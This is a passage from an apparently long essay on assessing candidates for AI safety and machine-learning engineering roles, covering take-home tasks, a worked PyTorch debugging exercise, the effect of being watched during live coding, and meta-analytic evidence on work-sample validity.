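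The graders weren't consistent with themselves either. Messer and colleagues included one assignment from the first batch in a second batch two weeks later. Of the 22 graders who didn't notice the repeat, only one gave it the same four grades both times.

Employers can probably grade more consistently than the students did. Many of them had never graded before, and their rubric relied on phrases like "some tasks are incomplete", which leave a lot to the grader's judgment. The students also agreed more on very good and very bad work, and an employer only deciding whom to interview may not need fine distinctions in the middle. But a research write-up leaves more room for opinion than a first-year Java program does.

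Graders using the probe rubric check whether the candidate noticed that the same cities appear on both sides of the split, and two graders should seldom disagree about that. A review of 75 studies, which Messer and colleagues summarise, found that rubrics can improve reliability when they are specific to the topic and come with worked examples or training for graders. But a very specific rubric may leave no way to credit a good answer its author didn't foresee. For example, a candidate might miss the duplicate wordings but notice that the true statements mention China far more often than the false ones, and a grader should be able to reward that.

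Adding graders makes the average score more reliable, though each one helps less than the last. If the scores of any two graders correlate at *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* graders is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* = 0.5, two graders reach 0.67 and four reach 0.8. Using two graders, with a third for disputes, seems a sensible compromise because every reading takes a researcher's time.

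Epoch AI grades its take-home blind. Blind grading requires some care with code, because file paths often contain the candidate's user name and a link to a public repository reveals the candidate's identity.

### Time, equipment and starter code

Two and a half hours is tight for the probe task. A candidate who spends the first hour installing software and working out how to extract activations may reach 82% just before the deadline, with no time left to check the result. Starter code that loads the model and saves the activations would leave most of the session for the baseline and the leakage check, where candidates differ most. But the employer wouldn't learn whether candidates could have written that code themselves. If the starter code includes the faulty random split, the employer should tell candidates that they are responsible for checking it, because otherwise the task partly tests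 how far they trust a prospective employer.

A longer task gives candidates time to recover from a false start. Nanda's applicants have 12 hours, so they can abandon an idea after four and still finish. They also choose their own problem, which tests a skill that a fixed brief can't. They get up to two extra hours to write a summary. But a task this long can take up a whole weekend. Candidates can also exceed an unsupervised time limit, and those with the most free time can exceed it the most.

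Take-home tasks can take up many hours of applicants' time in total. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* counts 87 people who completed a five-hour take-home for a stream that Anthropic and OpenAI run jointly, which adds up to about 435 hours. Paying applicants makes this fairer, and METR promised in its 2023 notice to pay for any test expected to take over an hour. Payment may also keep people in the process. Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* reports that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy paid applicants for three remote work tests and that fewer than 1% explicitly withdrew, though this figure excludes anyone who saw the process and never applied.

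Differences in equipment are easier to fix. One candidate may have a powerful graphics processor and another an old laptop, which matters if the task involves training a large model. For the probe task, the employer could send the activations, which take up about 8 megabytes for 1,000 statements with 2,048 four-byte numbers each. Scale AI's penalty for large models had a similar effect, intended or not, because a model with 5 million parameters fits easily on a laptop. If the task needs more computing power, the employer can give every candidate the same rented machine and budget. The employer can then also see whether candidates spend the budget on useful runs.

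### The follow-up conversation

A conversation about the submission can show whether the candidate understands it. In *Tips for cracking the AI safety technical interview*, Yong and Joseph tell candidates to be ready to defend the design decisions and surprising results in their own projects, and to say what would change their minds. For the probe task, an interviewer might ask what the candidate would have concluded if the word counts had also scored 75% on the clean statements. A candidate who understood the comparison can answer at once that the result would no longer have been evidence of the model's knowledge. To keep the grading blind, the employer needs to record the marks before this conversation.

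Apollo holds its role-specific interviews after its take-home, so interviewers can ask candidates about their work. Epoch held its interviews first, so it had to judge the written work without such questions, but candidates who failed an interview didn't have to spend hours on the task.

Generally Intelligent, an AI company since renamed Imbue, let candidates who consistently underperform in live interviews ask for a take-home coding exercise instead, according to its *Our technical hiring process* (2023). This is considerate to people who do much better without an audience, but the company then has to compare candidates who took different tests.

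### Realism and the noise of a single task

The probe task includes much of what the coding screens leave out: chance variation, a result that looks fine but isn't, and a conclusion that the candidate has to word carefully. Work samples in general predict job performance moderately well, which is some reason to expect this realism to be useful. But the task covers only one problem. A candidate who trained probes for a master's thesis may finish in an hour, while an equally able engineer who has spent three years on evaluations has to learn what an activation is. Adding graders can't correct for this difference in experience, because they all read the same piece of work.

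Open Philanthropy faced this trade-off when testing analysts rather than engineers. Muehlhauser reports that a new test that closely imitated the job may have given too much credit for already knowing particular ideas. Tests borrowed from the charity evaluator GiveWell, which had refined them over years, seemed fairer and more reliable but less relevant to the work. Two short tasks on different topics would probably reveal more about a candidate than one long task of the same total length, though the candidate would have less time in each to go back and question a result.

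Even a long, realistic test may not show how good a candidate is. In most cases Open Philanthropy's team didn't feel it could judge its candidates well until about two months into a three-month trial, partly because much of the work was new and poorly defined, as research often is. Nanda calls assessing applicants "super noisy" even with 12 hours of work to read, and doesn't rely on it for the final choice. About 32 people go on to a paid five-week programme that ends with a two-week research sprint in pairs, and Nanda picks about eight of them, based largely on the sprint.

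## Debugging exercises

A debugging exercise gives the candidate faulty code that someone else wrote, whereas a take-home task tests debugging only if the candidate has time left after building something.

Exponent's *Anthropic Interview* gives one machine-learning engineer's account of a debugging exercise, from November 2025. The final round included a 198-line script that prepared data for training a model. The interviewers hinted at two bugs and asked the candidate to fix those and any others, but the candidate ran out of time. Carlson's *Anthropic Machine Learning Engineer Interview Guide* describes a 60-minute screen in which candidates start from an error message and may use Claude. Both accounts come from the same interview-preparation site, so they don't show how common either format is. Employers can also hide a bug in a larger task, as Anthropic did in its first take-home for performance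 engineers.

### Crashes, silent faults and flawed experiments

An error message makes debugging much easier. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) counts exceptions, endless hangs and memory errors as crashes, all of which a program can detect. Code with a silent fault finishes running but gives a wrong result. No general test can catch such faults, because the right result depends on what the code is supposed to compute. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) gives the example of a model that loses accuracy when a user saves and reloads it.

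*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check the training of language models. It found 61 problems across five models and three training frameworks, and 32 of them were silent. In one case, the loading code swapped the rows and columns of some of a model's weight matrices. The matrices were square, so checking their shape couldn't catch the mistake. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts, started at 17.08 instead of 1.48 and then fell, as it does in a healthy run. Guessing at random among a million tokens would give a loss of only 13.8, so the starting value was a strong clue for anyone who knew what to expect. In another case, the training code skipped the token that ends a reply, so the model didn't learn to stop.

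Sometimes the code does what its author intended, but the experiment can't support the conclusion. For example, a team might compare a new training method with an old one but give the new one twice as many training steps. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) planted 1,858 such flaws in descriptions of published experiments. About a fifth were comparisons like this one, where something else changes along with the method. Under 3% were data leakage, the flaw in the probe task.

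Silent faults can take up a large share of a project. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz (2018) recalls a couple of months of failed runs caused by a mistake in rescaling the data, during which the affected component's accuracy looked fine. Getting the system to work on a supposedly simple problem took four times as long as writing the first version, and a side project planned for three months took eight. This is one person's experience in an unusually unstable branch of machine learning, but professional teams lose time too. Wen and colleagues cite a company platform where diagnosing an escalated training failure took 34.7 hours on average.

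### A training script with three faults

Suppose a candidate has an hour to debug a 150-line PyTorch script that trains a small language model on English prose. The model reads 256 tokens at a time. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary of 50,257 a probability of coming next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token. The script runs without an error, but the loss drops from 10.99 to below 1 within a minute and then swings up and down.

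The starting value looks right. An untrained model should give each of the 50,257 tokens about the same probability, so the loss should be near ln(50,257), or 10.82. Random initial weights make the model's scores slightly unequal, which adds about half the variance of the scores to the loss. A variance of a third would bring the loss to 10.99. A start at 40 would have suggested initial weights that were far too large. This check gives only a clue, though. Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, found standard image models that start at two to six times the expected loss because of questionable default settings.

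The swings could mean that the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is too high. They could also mean that the script never resets its gradients, the numbers it uses to adjust each weight. PyTorch adds every new gradient to the stored one until the program clears it, so without a reset each step uses the sum of all gradients so far.

A single weight *w* with a loss of *w*²/2, trained by plain gradient descent, shows the effect. The gradient is *w*, and the best value is 0. Starting from 1 with a learning rate of 0.1, *w* should shrink by a tenth each step and reach 0.39 after nine steps. Without gradient resets, it overshoots 0 at step 5 and reaches −1.00 at step 9, as far from 0 as it started.

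Lowering the learning rate only delays the problem. At 0.01, *w* overshoots at step 16 instead of step 5, so a short run looks fixed. A better test is to set the learning rate to zero, disable dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the model), and feed the model the same batch three times. Nothing changes between steps, so the size of the gradient should stay the same. If it goes 1.2, 2.4, 3.6, the gradients are accumulating, which no learning rate could cause. The fix is to call `optimizer.zero_grad()` before computing each new gradient.

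The loss now falls smoothly to 0.01, even on the validation text, which the script holds back from training. To reach that loss, the model would have to assign the correct next token a probability of about 99%, which isn't believable for ordinary prose. There are three likely explanations.

The script may not shift the targets by one. The model should predict token 11 from tokens 1 to 10, but if the target is token 10, it only has to copy its input. Or the causal mask, which stops the model from looking at later tokens, may be missing, so the model can see the token it has to predict. The validation text may also be in the training set, in which case the model could have memorised it.

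| Test | Targets not shifted | No causal mask | Validation text in training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfit one batch | Loss near 0 | Loss near 0 | Loss near 0 |
| Print one row of inputs and targets | Identical | Offset by one | Offset by one |
| Change the last token and compare earlier outputs | Same | Different | Same |
| Generate text from a prompt | Repeats the last token | Garbled | Recites training text |

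Overfitting one batch means training on the same few sequences until the model has memorised them. It is a standard piece of advice, which Karpathy (2019), in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, helped to popularise, but here it can't separate the explanations because the loss would reach zero under all of them. Printing a row takes a second and shows that inputs and targets are identical. The fault is in the code that loads the data:

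```python
x = data[i : i + 256]
y = data[i : i + 256]    # should be data[i + 1 : i + 257]
```

After this repair, the loss settles at 0.4, which still means a typical probability of 67% for the correct token. The generated text is garbled, so the candidate checks the mask:

```python
changed = x.clone()
changed[:, -1] = (x[:, -1] + 1) % 50257
gap = model(x)[:, :-1] - model(changed)[:, :-1]
print(gap.abs().max())
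```

With a working causal mask, changing the last token can't affect the outputs at earlier positions, so the difference in those outputs should be zero. Here it is 0.8, and the candidate finds that the call to PyTorch's attention function lacks `is_causal=True`. The generated text was poor because the model had learned to look up the next token in its input, and that token isn't there during generation.

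In the next run, the loss falls to about 6 after a few minutes, which is roughly as uncertain as choosing among 400 equally likely tokens. This is the highest final loss of the session, but the only one that reflects the model's real performance. Two of the three repairs raised the loss, so a candidate who judged them by the loss would undo them. The candidate should instead repeat the three targeted tests, then overfit one batch. The overfitting test is now informative because the model no longer has access to the answers and has to learn them.

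Gwardys planted bugs in 191 models, and the popular test of overfitting one batch caught 22% of them. In a separate set of models, it caught none of the 27 cases where the model ignored the mask that hides padding. Another test, similar to the causal-mask test above, swaps one input and checks that unrelated outputs stay the same. It revealed a real bug in timm, a widely used library of image models, where one model's predictions for an image depended on the other images in the batch.

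Checks on the model alone would still miss many bugs. Gwardys examined two collections of real bugs and found that most of the silent bugs were in the surrounding code, such as the training loop or the data loading. The unshifted targets and the missing reset are both examples.

### What an interviewer can score

An interviewer who counts only repaired faults misses much of what the exercise reveals. The order of a candidate's hypotheses shows whether they start with explanations that are likely and easy to check. Their choice of tests shows whether they understand how to distinguish between explanations. Similarly, the AI agents in Amazon's system choose the easiest test that could reject the current hypothesis, then rerun the failed job with one change to confirm the cause.

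One candidate might add the missing reset after running the test with a learning rate of zero, and another might add it on a hunch. The hunch deserves some credit, since experienced engineers recognise common faults. Asking the second candidate what else could have caused the swings, and how to rule it out, would show whether they understand the problem.

The interviewer also needs to check each repair separately, because the final metric can hide faults that remain. *BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models could repair machine-learning projects containing planted bugs. A full repair required a genuine fix for every bug, not a workaround such as lowering the learning rate. With ten bugs per project, Claude Opus 5.5 recovered 92.2% of the original performance on average but fully repaired only 3 of 22 projects. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recovered 86.4% but fully repaired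 7. The difference between 3 and 7 could be chance, but recovered performance was a poor guide to how many bugs either model left behind.

False alarms matter as well, since a candidate who rewrites every suspicious line will probably catch some real faults. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested an AI code reviewer on programs that had already passed their visible tests. Over eight readings, it flagged 30% of the faulty programs and 16% of the correct ones. Flagging 30% of the faulty programs would be much less impressive if it had also flagged 30% of the correct ones.

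Dong also looked at 57 faulty programs that the first three groups of reviewers had all missed. For 44 of them, two AI raters agreed that the written specification didn't settle what the program should do. Interviewers can avoid this problem by telling candidates what the script is for. For example, a missing causal mask is a fault in a model that predicts the next token, but some language models are supposed to read text in both directions.

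### How the exercise fails

Candidates can memorise lists of common bugs. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to build a benchmark of silent training faults and the same model to review the drafts. The reviewing model flagged a task with a missing gradient reset as a well-known pitfall that the tested models had probably memorised. Those models had scored close to full marks on it. The invented script has the same weakness, so an employer might keep the missing reset as a warm-up and add faults specific to the script.

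A fault that hides the others can also determine the whole result. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of finding each of three faults. If the faults are independent, the candidate finds none of them in about 3% of interviews. If the first must be fixed before the others are visible, that rises to 30%. An interviewer can reduce this effect by revealing the first fault after 15 minutes and noting that the candidate needed help.

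Candidates may also miss a bug because they don't know the library. In JAX, another common machine-learning library, the gradient function returns a fresh result each time, so even a skilled debugger who has always used JAX has little reason to suspect that gradients are accumulating. Offering the script in both libraries would help, though the two versions wouldn't be equally hard.

Short training runs are as unrealistic in a debugging exercise as in a timed coding screen. Rahtz's runs could take ten hours, and he wasted weeks trying one idea per night. He made progress by switching to "experimenting a little and thinking a lot" and keeping a detailed log of hypotheses and results. An employer could allow only five training runs but unlimited small tests, so that candidates have to think about what they would learn from each run.

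### Debugging as a skill

Much of the argument that debugging is a distinct skill relies on experiences like Rahtz's. Rahtz felt the project had greatly improved their engineering but not their research ability, which they thought depended more on finding good ideas. A debugging exercise is therefore a poor substitute for discussing what to study next.

Researchers have measured debugging more systematically in AI models. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 fully repaired 95.5% of projects with one bug, 31.8% with five and 13.6% with ten. If it had fixed each bug independently with a 95.5% chance, it would have fully repaired about 79% of the projects with five bugs and 63% of those with ten. The comparison is rough because the bugs differed between the groups, but the gap is large enough to suggest that finding several bugs takes something more than finding one, perhaps the persistence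 to keep looking after the result seems right. The bugs that an AI judge rated most realistic were the hardest to fix. Many were poor modelling choices that looked plausible in the code.

AI agents are also starting to debug real training runs. In *No Second Run* (2026), agents noticed odd internal measurements during pilot runs of a large model and traced them to the code and settings responsible.

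Models seem less reliable at judging whether an experiment makes sense. Ebadian and colleagues showed them pairs of experiment descriptions, one of which contained a planted flaw, and presented each pair in both orders. Claude Opus 5 chose the sound description both times for 77.9% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. The test left out pairs that a panel of models had found easy, so the score would be higher on a typical set. Some models preferred the flawed experiment because its description disclosed the flaw or followed common practice. An interviewer could test candidates for the same mistake by giving them a working script and a clear, conventional description of an experiment that can't answer its question.

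## Pair programming and other live coding

Live coding lets employers follow a candidate's reasoning as it happens. For example, an interviewer who sits in on a debugging exercise can ask why the candidate suspects one line rather than another. But being watched can also make the candidate reason worse.

### What "pair programming" can mean

Employers use the term "pair programming" for different kinds of interview. In watched coding, the interviewer sets a problem and watches. In assisted coding, the interviewer knows the answer and helps when the candidate gets stuck. In joint problem-solving, neither person has seen the problem before, so the interviewer has to work on it too.

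Kaplan-Moss argues in a guide that an interview is pair programming only if the interviewer also writes code, and that just watching is bad practice because it is very stressful for the candidate. The guide's sample schedule has four 25-minute sessions in which the candidate and the interviewer take turns at the keyboard, and lasts nearly two and a half hours with breaks. Needham (2010), in *Pair Programming*, describes interviews in which the candidate types most of the time and a second interviewer sometimes observes. VMware's *The developer hiring process is broken* describes a 45-minute session at Pivotal, a software company, where the candidate and an employee write code together. Pivotal looks for empathy and communication as well as speed, and invites successful candidates back to pair with several teams.

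In September 2023, the hiring process at Generally Intelligent (now Imbue), which isn't a safety organisation, included a 90-minute "collaborative interview" with a senior member of the technical staff. In the June 2026 version, the interview lasts 60 to 90 minutes and the pair choose a problem that neither has seen. The problems are about as hard as the hardest ones in the top division of Topcoder, a programming competition, and the pair may write very little code. The company likes this interview because its staff spend much of their time solving new problems together.

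### The live rounds for Anthropic's fellows

The information about the live rounds comes from candidates, who describe 55 minutes of plain Python, 55 minutes on language models and the 15-minute brainstorm. The candidate who quoted the invitation on Glassdoor failed the coding screen and did not reach the live rounds.

Someone who did reach them describes them in Exponent's *AI Safety Fellow Interview Experience*, which the site files under its guide for machine-learning engineers. The language-model round took place in a notebook, a web page for writing and running code. The notebook held 20 to 30 lines of Python with two unfinished functions, which the candidate had to complete so that a model's output had the right form. Anthropic had told the candidate to test the notebook and its graphics processor beforehand, to avoid spending interview time on setup, and had ruled out help from a language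 model.

The rounds seem to have changed during 2025. In February, the blog *Fail. Learn. Repeat.* described a live coding hour with one medium-difficulty LeetCode question, while the Exponent candidate had no algorithm round. Anthropic's August posting still listed a five-hour take-home with a 30-minute review. If the notebook round replaced it, candidates save most of a working day, but Anthropic no longer sees how they recover from a false start. The accounts also conflict. In Glassdoor's *Fellowship Interview* (2026), a candidate interviewed in London in September 2025 reports four or five more rounds after the coding interview.

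The brainstorm is live but hardly collaborative. The Exponent candidate had to discuss how to align a model with its intended objectives, and got no feedback, so couldn't tell whether to continue or change direction. The blogger was silent for about three minutes, a fifth of the round, on the first of two questions. The blogger thought of many ideas after the call, and was rejected soon afterward.

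OpenAI's safety team used a different format for its MATS fellows in 2026. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, written by an accepted applicant, describes a single 25-minute interview with no coding. The applicant received a paper the day before, presented it and then discussed research interests. This format gives people time to think, but the applicant spent about ten hours preparing, which not everyone can do at a day's notice.

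### Solving a problem in front of someone

*Does Stress Impact Technical Interview Performance?*, a 2020 paper by researchers at North Carolina State University and Microsoft, describes a controlled experiment that measured the effect of being watched. The researchers randomly assigned computer science students to solve a problem at a whiteboard, either alone in a closed room or in front of an experimenter. Only the watched students had to think aloud. All the students wore eye-tracking glasses. Behroozi's 2022 dissertation, *Toward Fixing Bad Practices in Software Engineering Hiring Process*, reprints the study in full.

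The task was to find the longest stretch of a text in which no character repeats. For "pwwkew", the answer is "wke". Students had 30 minutes and could use any programming language. The researchers then turned each solution into working code, correcting the syntax where necessary, and ran it on three test cases the students had already seen. A student had to pass all three to succeed.

| Result | Watched, thinking aloud (26 students) | Alone (22 students) |
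|---|---|---|
| Passed all three test cases | 10 (38%) | 14 (64%) |
| Median number passed | 1 | 3 |
| Mean number passed | 1.58 | 2.29 |
| Frustration and stress, from 1 to 21 | 11 | 7 |

The median and mean leave out three students who ran out of time.

In the NC State press release *Tech Sector Job Interviews Assess Anxiety, Not Software Skills*, co-author Chris Parnin says that the watched students performed half as well as the unwatched ones. The medians differ by more than that, but the watched students' mean was only 31% lower. Their pass rate was 25 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval from about −3 to 48 points, so chance could explain that difference. For the number of test cases passed, Behroozi reports *p* = 0.038, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. That is from a one-sided test, which considers only the possibility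 that an audience hurts performance, and a two-sided test on the same scores gives 0.077. An audience probably does hurt performance, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of being watched from the effect of thinking aloud. In *Asynchronous Technical Interviews* (Behroozi, Parnin and Brown, 2022), 24 students recorded their screens and voices while solving problems aloud, alone. Two of the researchers judged 20 of these explanations effective, compared with 13 of 24 from the watched students in the earlier experiment. This suggests that people can think aloud quite well alone. But the recorded students solved different problems, used an online editor instead of a whiteboard and had an hour instead of 30 minutes.

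The time limit itself may affect how well candidates perform. Pursuit's *Stressed and rushed?* describes a University of Melbourne study that put 42 people through a mock job interview to stress them. Stress had little or no effect on the quality of their decisions until the researchers added time pressure. The decisions did not involve code, but an employer could still try giving candidates more time.

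The whiteboard experiment had other limits. It used a single problem and students from one university, many of whom found a whiteboard awkward for writing code. The effect might be smaller for Anthropic's candidates because they type, but it might be larger because they also have a job at stake. The experimenter also gave no help, and told a student who asked whether the code looked correct only to complete it as well as possible. The results therefore apply to coding while someone watches, and Behroozi leaves open whether an interviewer who joined in would make things better or worse.

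Lower scores don't in themselves make watched coding a bad test. If an audience cost everyone the same number of points, the best candidate would still come first. The trouble starts when some people lose many more points than others. Suppose that these losses have nothing to do with ability, and that *r* is their spread (standard deviation) divided by the spread in ability. With no other source of error, the correlation between watched scores and ability is

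1 / √(1 + *r*²).

The correlation is 0.89 when losses vary half as much as ability, and 0.71 when they vary equally. We can't estimate *r* from the experiment because each student worked in only one setting. An employer could estimate it by giving the same people several comparable problems, some alone and some with an interviewer.

The losses may be larger for women. All four women who worked alone solved the problem, while none of the five who completed the session in front of the experimenter did. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, and Parnin says that firm conclusions would require a larger sample. If the pattern held up, it would be a serious objection to watched coding.

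### What hints do to the score

Employers accept these problems partly because they want to know what a candidate is like to work with. Yong and Joseph tell candidates that this is why interviewers judge their communication in technical rounds. Pairing is also part of some safety jobs. In *Research Engineer*, FAR.AI offers its engineers mentorship through pair programming and code review.

How much an interviewer learns about collaboration depends on the format. An interviewer who only watches can judge how clearly the candidate explains things. One who helps can also see whether the candidate understands a hint or merely follows it. One who solves the problem with the candidate can see whether the candidate builds on someone else's idea, catches a partner's mistake and admits to being lost.

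But help makes scores harder to compare. Suppose a notebook exercise contains this function, which should return a language model's scores for the token that comes after each prompt in a batch:

```python
def next_token_scores(model, ids, mask):
    logits = model(ids, attention_mask=mask).logits
    return logits[:, -1]
```

The prompts have different lengths, so the code that prepares the batch adds padding to the end of the shorter ones. The function reads the scores at the last position, which for those prompts is padding. It works on a single prompt and gives wrong answers for most of a mixed batch. The fix is to find the last real token in each row:

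```python
    last = mask.sum(dim=1) - 1
    return logits[torch.arange(len(ids)), last]
```

Suppose two equally good candidates would each find this fault in ten minutes without help. The first candidate's interviewer waits while they find it. The second candidate's interviewer becomes uncomfortable with the silence and mentions padding after three minutes. If that interviewer ignores the hint when scoring, the second candidate looks much faster than the first. Deducting points for the hint penalizes the candidate for help they didn't need.

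Refusing all help would also distort the score. *Hiring is Broken*, Behroozi, Parnin and Barik's study of comments on the technology forum Hacker News, quotes a programmer whose own boss interviewed them for another job at the same company. The programmer went blank on a topic they had taught the boss six months earlier. A reminder of this calmed them down enough to think clearly again. An interviewer who gave no help would have concluded that they didn't know the topic.

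Fixed prompts are a reasonable compromise. For the padding fault, an employer might write these in advance:

| Help | When the candidate gets it | Highest mark still available |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4 |
| "Does one prompt get the same scores alone and in a batch?" | After 8 minutes without progress | 3 |
| "What is in the last column for the shorter prompts?" | 5 minutes later | 2 |
| The interviewer explains the fault | 5 minutes later | 1 |

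Every candidate now gets the same help at about the same point, and nobody has to spend the whole interview stuck on one line. Interviewers still have to decide what counts as progress, so they will sometimes disagree. Hiring research generally favours interviews with fixed questions and scoring guides over free conversation.

Behroozi and colleagues also recommend telling candidates the criteria in advance. One commenter said a friend had checked that pseudocode (an informal sketch of a program) was acceptable, but the interviewer then complained about missing semicolons.

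A scoring guide can also cover collaboration if it lists behavior an interviewer can observe. "Tested the interviewer's suggestion before adopting it" is easier to agree on than "good communicator", which can lead interviewers to reward people they like. The interviewer could warn the candidate that some suggestions may be mistaken, then make one that is deliberately wrong, such as averaging the scores over all positions.

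None of this works well for joint problem-solving. An interviewer who doesn't know the answer can't prepare hints, and when each pair chooses its own problem, two candidates seldom face the same one. A strong interviewer may also solve most of the problem and think the session went well. Imbue uses dedicated interviewers to keep its earlier coding round consistent, but it can't standardise the joint round in the same way. A second interviewer, as in Needham's sessions, could record who proposed each idea. Pairing with several teams, as at Pivotal, would make the result depend less on one partner.

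### Live coding and daily research

Some research work happens in front of others, such as tracing a failed run with a colleague or answering an objection in a meeting. Anthropic says in its hiring guidance that it wants to see how candidates think through problems in real time. But its fellows then have four months for a project and can step away to think as often as they need.

The more worrying difference is in how people check their work. Behroozi observed that students who worked alone were more likely to trace their code by hand on a test input. In the later study by Behroozi and colleagues, 12 of the 24 recorded students checked their solution against a test case, compared with 5 of the 24 watched ones. The longer time limit may explain some of this. Even so, a watched round could make people seem less careful than they are about checking their work, a habit that protects a research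 team from undetected errors.

Behroozi suggests letting candidates solve the problem alone and explain their solution afterwards, though she presents this as an idea to test. In a 55-minute round, a candidate could work alone for 25 minutes, then spend 30 minutes explaining the code and extending it with the interviewer. The interviewer should stay reachable by text while the candidate works alone, because one student in the private room misunderstood the question, had nobody to ask and left the study.

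## What hiring research says about work samples and software interviews

Safety employers that prefer take-home tasks and debugging exercises to algorithm puzzles are relying on an argument with three premises:

1. Tests that resemble a job predict performance in it better than tests that don't.
2. Machine-learning tasks resemble research engineering more than algorithm puzzles do.
3. A task of a few hours captures enough of the resemblance to make a difference.

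If all of this is true, a task like the truth probe should predict experimental productivity better than an algorithm interview does. Psychologists have studied for decades whether tests that resemble a job better predict performance in it, mostly in other occupations. They call a test a work sample if the candidate does a piece of the job or a close imitation of it. There is much less research on programmers, and very little on research engineers.

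### Employers see only the people they hire

The predictive validity of a test is hard to measure because an employer can't observe how rejected applicants would have performed. Suppose scores correlate at 0.30 with performance among all applicants. The people hired all have fairly high scores, so differences in their performance come mostly from other things, and the correlation among them is lower. Psychologists call this range restriction.

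If the employer hires on the test score alone, the correlation among the people hired is

*r′* = *ur* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1)),

where *r* is the correlation among all applicants, and *u* is the spread of scores among those hired divided by the spread among applicants. With *r* = 0.30 and *u* = 0.5, this gives

*r′* = 0.15 / √(1 − 0.0675) ≈ 0.16.

If scores follow a bell curve, an employer that hires roughly the top quarter of applicants gets a *u* of 0.5, so that value isn't extreme. Hiring the top tenth lowers *u* to 0.41 and *r′* to 0.13. With 50 hires, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.16 runs from about −0.12 to 0.42, so an employer could easily conclude that a useful test is worthless. MATS's finding that CodeSignal scores didn't predict ratings in one cohort has the same limitation, because mentors rated only people whom MATS had admitted.

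Most employers select on several things at once, which can even reverse a correlation among the people they hire. *Berkson's paradox* (2015) gives the example of a university that scores applicants from 0 to 100 on both programming contests and job performance, and admits those with a total of at least 150. If the two scores are independent and every value is equally likely, their correlation among the admitted students is −0.5. A student who scores 55 in contests needs at least 95 for job performance, so the admitted students with low contest scores are all excellent workers.

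### The 1998 estimates and their revision

The claim that work samples are the best predictor of performance usually goes back to Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998). It brought together earlier meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) and ranked work samples highest, with a validity of 0.54. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues reexamined the evidence in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022) and lowered the estimates for most of the leading methods by 0.10 to 0.20. Their follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), lists the old and new figures side by side. The last column below gives the range of validity across settings, excluding the lowest and highest tenths.

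| Method | 1998 | Revised | Middle 80% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.21 |

A structured interview has fixed questions and a scoring guide, while an unstructured one is closer to free conversation.

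The estimates fell mainly because earlier researchers had corrected too much for range restriction. In about 80% of the studies, employers tested current employees, whom they had hired by other means. These employees' scores usually vary almost as much as applicants' scores. Earlier meta-analyses nevertheless corrected these studies with values of *u* from studies of applicants, where the restriction is often severe. Suppose a test correlates at 0.25 with performance among current employees. Correcting for range restriction with *u* = 0.5 raises this to 0.46, while a more realistic *u* of 0.95 raises it only to 0.26.

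Oh, Le and Roth object that range restriction can be strong among current employees too, for instance if the company hired them with a very similar test. Sackett and colleagues agree, but calculate that this requires a correlation above 0.70 between the new test and the old basis for hiring, and a hiring rate of one in ten or lower. They find it implausible that the average study met both conditions. This seems a good answer for the average study, but a safety lab that accepts one applicant in fifty and then tries out a new coding test on its staff might well be an exception.

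The revised figures could also be a little low. Sackett and colleagues did not correct for range restriction where they had no sound basis for estimating it, so any restriction in those studies still lowers the estimate. Disagreement between supervisors also lowers the correlation between their ratings and any test, and to correct for this they generally assumed a reliability of 0.60. For assessment centres, which are work samples for managers, they later switched to 0.46, and the estimate rose from 0.29 to 0.33. If supervisors agree as poorly about research as about management, the same adjustment would raise the figure for work samples from 0.33 to 0.38.

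### What the difference is worth

If scores follow a bell curve, the top tenth of scorers average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying this by the validity gives how much better than the average applicant they can be expected to perform if hired. The advantage is 0.58 standard deviations for a work sample with a validity of 0.33, and 0.74 for a structured interview with a validity of 0.42. About 73% of the people hired through the work sample would perform better than the average applicant, compared with 79% for the interview. A lottery would give 50%, so using either method instead of a lottery matters far more than which of the two is used.

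The advantage from a structured interview also varies more between settings, ranging from 0.32 to 1.16 standard deviations, compared with 0.37 to 0.79 for a work sample. An employer worried about ending up with a bad test might reasonably prefer the work sample despite its lower average. Some of this variation comes from differences in jobs and in how researchers measured performance, but Sackett and colleagues think careful design explains part of it.

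Employers can also use both, but the benefit depends on how much the two overlap. If an interview with a validity of 0.42 and a work sample with a validity of 0.33 correlate at 0.3, the best weighted combination has a validity of 0.47. If they correlate at 0.7, the combined validity stays at 0.42, so the second test adds almost nothing. For the same reason, a third coding round that resembles the first two probably adds little.

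### Realistic tasks and relevant content

The ranking partly supports the claim about resemblance. Sackett and colleagues point out that the top-ranked methods are specific to a job, while general measures of ability and personality tend to do worse. But work samples, which resemble the job most closely, rank below structured interviews and job knowledge tests. A job knowledge test for accountants might be a written exam on tax rules, which covers what they have to know but doesn't resemble their daily work. The averages come from different jobs and employers, so small differences in rank may mean nothing. Still, the ranking gives no reason to think that more realism always makes a test better.

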